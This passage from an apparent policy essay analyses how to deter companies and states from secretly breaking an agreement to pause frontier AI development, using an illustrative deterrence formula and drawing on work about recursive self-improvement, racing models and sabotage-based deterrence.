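| A prize ten times as large | 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 25 | 98% |
| The original prize, with suspicion | 100 | 0.2 | 500 | 25 | 89% |
| Suspicion with no prize | 0 | 0.2 | 500 | 25 | 80% |

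In the original example, inspectors could miss one violation in five, but once the prize has grown tenfold, they could miss only about one in 40. To keep the required chance of detection at 80%, the penalty would also have to grow tenfold, to 250.

In the last row, a party that wants nothing from cheating is as hard to deter as the greedy party in the first row. But inspection can reduce fear directly. If inspection cut q from 0.2 to 0.05, the required chance in the third row would fall from 89% to 83%.

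Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes a company policy that reflects a similar fear. A company would promise not to advance faster than it safely could, unless keeping the promise would leave it behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". Without the word "demonstrably", a company could release itself from the promise on the mere suspicion that the competitor was less cautious.

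### How strong the self-improvement loop is

The size of G depends largely on how much each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more researchers or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They estimate that a model gains one point when its algorithms become roughly 15% more efficient, and that 15% more research effort has recently produced about 15% more efficiency. Progress therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive, because that is enough to produce the next point.

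Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and the company's engineers reported that a recent model made them four times as productive. That works out to a gain of about 9% a point, compounded. A gain of 15% a point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

Even the 9% may be too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gain. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only 2% to 4% per point. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and recent models probably add more per point than earlier ones. It also leaves out models released in the autumn.

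Other evidence suggests the loop is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In Anthropic's tests of research decisions, Claude models from 2025 beat human researchers half the time, and the model it tested in April 2026 beat them 64% of the time. Anthropic also says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, thinks such figures reflect a helpful tool and are no cause for alarm.

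Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He could be right even if this feedback loop cannot yet sustain itself, since companies were also adding chips and staff.

The self-improvement loop could still run short of chips or data, or speed up progress only in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. A shortage of chips would affect some cheaters more than others. A hidden project or a new company with few chips has little to gain if research depends on large experiments, but becomes much more dangerous if clever algorithms are enough.

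### The case that states are harder

*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) records an early version of this argument. Some writers had called for regulation to slow the development of self-improving software, and others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat such regulation. The modern argument is that nobody can enforce a state's promise, states hide their work better than companies do, a state's survival may be at stake, and punishment would come too late.

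Without an enforcer, L is limited to what the rival can do by itself. But an agreement between the United States and China would have only two main parties, so each would have one rival to watch and could respond without organising anyone else. A missing enforcer does more damage to treaties with many members, because each member can leave the punishing to the others.

Secrecy lowers p. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) note that nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, specialized equipment, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers. They conclude that verification would require "incredibly intrusive monitoring" across each country's whole territory. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful because they expect a superintelligence project to need the largest data centres, which outsiders can see. They admit that control would become harder if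 developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power. Both become more likely as algorithms improve, so projects could become harder to detect as the prize grows.

A government may build a superintelligence despite the danger if it fears that a rival will. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if it doesn't. It considers these outcomes equally bad. A government that cares only about survival would then build, because 10% is less than 20%. It would hold back if inspections convinced it that the chance of China building one was below 10%.

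The same two authors argue that survival is usually a reason to cooperate. A race could lead to war, to an AI nobody controls, or to a dangerous concentration of power at home, so even a lone winner might be worse off than under mutual restraint. They give each country a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. Their printed table fits this argument only if the column player's payoff is listed first. With these payoffs, a country does better by holding back if it thinks the probability that its rival will also hold back is above 1/9, or about 11%.

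Gan's payoffs produce a prisoner's dilemma because a country gets more from advancing alone (3.2) than from a mutual pause (2.5). The disagreement is therefore about whether a country benefits from winning alone. In the trust dilemma, G is negative (2 − 10 = −8), so a country that trusted its rival would have no reason to cheat. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests he believes winning alone is beneficial.

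Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that American racing could provoke it to start. If they are right, American leaders who assume the worst are overestimating q.

Late punishment is perhaps the most serious of the four problems. After a nuclear violation, other states can still impose sanctions, but Shulman and Armstrong argue that a country that secretly started an intelligence explosion might be able to withstand anything its rivals did later. A rival only months behind could be many generations behind in technology. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the United States did not use its four-year monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union. With rapidly self-improving AI, a lead of a few months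 might be enough to disarm a rival.

The violator would still have to turn its model into power over a nuclear-armed rival. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat an attempt to destroy a country's nuclear forces even if a superintelligence planned the attack. Others expect espionage to erase any advantage. If either view is correct, the rival keeps some ability to punish and L does not fall to zero. But even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make a state quick to attack in a crisis.

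### Deterrence by sabotage

States can punish a defector by wrecking its project, which companies cannot lawfully do to each other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base their plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) on this threat because they do not believe in voluntary pauses. They argue that armed forces want the same capabilities that would trigger a pause, and they expect states to abandon any treaty that has neither verification nor force behind it.

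Hendrycks and colleagues call their alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival seeking dominance would escalate in steps. It would start by spying, then secretly corrupt the rival's training data or bribe insiders to tamper with the model. It would then openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and fire missiles as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues think the target could not protect itself for long. No defence can now stop hypersonic missiles from hitting a data centre above ground, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build.

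Sabotage could raise L, because the violator would lose its data centre as well as the agreement. It could also raise p, because it could still work after it was too late for the rival to catch up by resuming its own research. If the prize is 1,000 and the threat of sabotage raises the penalty from 25 to 500, the chance of detection needed to deter a violation falls from 98% to 67%.

However, a state can sabotage only what it has found, so the threat is weakest against a small hidden site. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if AI made projects very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, deterrence would rest on missile strikes alone, which it describes as dangerously unstable. A strong self-improvement loop would probably make this happen sooner. Katzke and Futerman also warn that a government might order a limited strike, wrongly believing that the war would stay limited.

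Attacking the wrong data centre is another danger. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on which projects are unacceptable, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections. They suggest that AI inspectors could one day read a project's code and report only whether it complied, which would keep its secrets from human inspectors. In their view, the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to admit inspectors, but it could also lead a state to hide its project, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

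### The case that companies are harder

Close competition is the main reason to expect more trouble from companies. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a skill level and chooses how many precautions to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precautions wins. The chance of disaster is one minus the winner's level of precautions. Each team also has a level of enmity towards the others, which reaches 1 when a rival's success would be as bad for the team as a disaster.

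When all the teams know one another's skill, the leader's precautions equal its lead in skill divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead takes half the possible precautions, while one that is 0.1 ahead takes only a tenth, which makes the chance of disaster 90%. If skill varies between 0 and 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 83% with two teams and 92% with five. These percentages come from a deliberately simple model and are not forecasts, but they illustrate why five American companies a few weeks apart might take more risks than two countries six to 12 months apart.

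More information makes the race more dangerous in this model. With two teams and the same settings, the chance of disaster is 75% if neither team knows the other's skill or its own. The model doesn't include an agreement that inspectors could verify, so this result isn't an argument against embedded evaluators. It suggests that evaluators should tell rivals whether a company has stopped, but not how far ahead it is.

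A lead of a few weeks also becomes more valuable as AI progress speeds up. In Gan's scenario, the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second about three. A four-week lead therefore averages about 3% of the scale in the first half and about 15% in the second. Even if the gap between two companies stayed the same in weeks, the gain from widening it could grow fivefold.

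Earlier sections gave four more reasons why companies are hard to hold to a promise. One statute could deal with much of the problem:

| Why companies are hard to restrain | What a statute could do | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals are weeks apart | Impose the same wait on all of them | Secret work during the wait |
| Their losses stop at what they own | Let an agency halt training, and punish managers | Harm larger than any company could repay |
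| Investors want a better model soon | Remove the fear of losing customers to a domestic rival | Bills for idle chips |
| New companies can enter | Cover developers by computing power instead of revenue | Companies abroad |
| They may not lawfully agree to stop | Replace the agreement with a legal duty | Nothing, for companies that only obey the law |

No comparable act could restrain states. Companies may therefore be harder to contain now only because governments have not used the powers available to them. That is little comfort if governments still don't use those powers. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, and that a record third of American wealth is invested in those shares. Legislators who slowed the industry would risk many voters' savings.

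A statute also has to take effect in time, and the hardest company to contain may be one that crosses the self-improvement threshold while the bill is still in committee.

### Why the two levels may be inseparable

Governments may not leave the most powerful AI in private hands. Shulman and Armstrong expected that states that took AI seriously would want control over any system that could start an intelligence explosion. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how such a project might use the Defense Production Act to channel chips to a desert compound that Chinese satellites would easily spot.

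After a government takeover, a promise between two companies would become a matter between two states. The company's work might no longer be subject to evaluators, state fines or whistleblower laws. The government would be most tempted to take over when G was largest, so these safeguards could disappear just before the threshold.

Even without a takeover, a company's lead is also its country's lead. If OpenAI secretly broke a pause and pulled ahead, American officials who stopped it would be giving up an advantage over China, so they might prefer a small fine to a halt. It would hardly matter to the Chinese government whether OpenAI or the US government owned the chips.

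A company could also become too powerful for its government to control, even through courts and police. Katzke and Futerman warn that whoever controlled a superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or a security agency, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, making a coup far more likely.

So far, the events of 2026 suggest that the company and state levels remain separate, since both Washington and California acted against leading American companies. The merging of the two levels is a prediction about a later stage, and it gives governments a reason to limit themselves as well as companies before then.

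### Three cases

The extended formula can compare two American companies with a secret state project. All the numbers below are invented. The companies' prize is five times the one in the first section because a four-week lead is worth more near the threshold. The state's prize is larger still, and the state has more to lose from falling behind.

| Case | G | qS | L | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
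| Two US companies, no statute | 500 | 100 | 25 | 96% |
| Two US companies, with evaluators and a power to halt training | 500 | 25 | 500 | 51% |
| Secret state project, risking only a small penalty | 1,000 | 400 | 25 | 98% |
| Secret state project, risking sabotage | 1,000 | 400 | 500 | 74% |

Without a statute, two US companies four weeks apart are about as hard to deter as the state. Adding evaluators and an agency with the power to halt training nearly halves the chance of detection needed to deter them. The agency would have to act within days, because the honest company is only four weeks behind and might resume work instead of waiting for a decision. It would also have to be willing to stop the American leader while China is catching up.

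The argument that defection by states is harder to contain applies well to a secret state project. Even with sabotage, the required chance of detection is well above the companies' 51%. A limited supply of chips could help. If the self-improvement loop depends on large experiments, a government working with the few chips it managed to hide might have a prize of 200 instead of 1,000, and the required chance would fall from 74% to 55%. Limited chips would help less if the government seized or stole a finished frontier model, because it would then need only enough chips to improve it.

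A developer in a country outside the pact might buy enough chips to reach the frontier. The formula does not describe its choice, because it has made no promise to break, but its progress affects the choices of those inside the pact. If a party to the pact in the first section's example thought there was a 10% chance that the outsider would overtake it, its temptation to defect would rise by 50, and the required chance of detection would rise from 80% to 86%. An outsider can therefore weaken a pact even when the rivals who made it are both honest.

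Secrecy is a smaller problem with this company than with a state, because the company probably wants customers and investors. An American statute could not bind it directly, but the United States and its allies control much of the supply of advanced chips. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track these chips as carefully as enriched uranium, mainly to keep them from terrorists and hostile regimes. This tracking would also show which foreign companies could soon reach the frontier.

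How hard the company is to stop depends on its host government. If the government treats the company as a national champion, other countries have to bargain with a state, and a threat to sabotage a data centre in a friendly country would hardly be credible. Those countries could instead offer the host a share of the chips and a place among the inspectors if it joined the pact, and refuse to supply its data centres if it did not.
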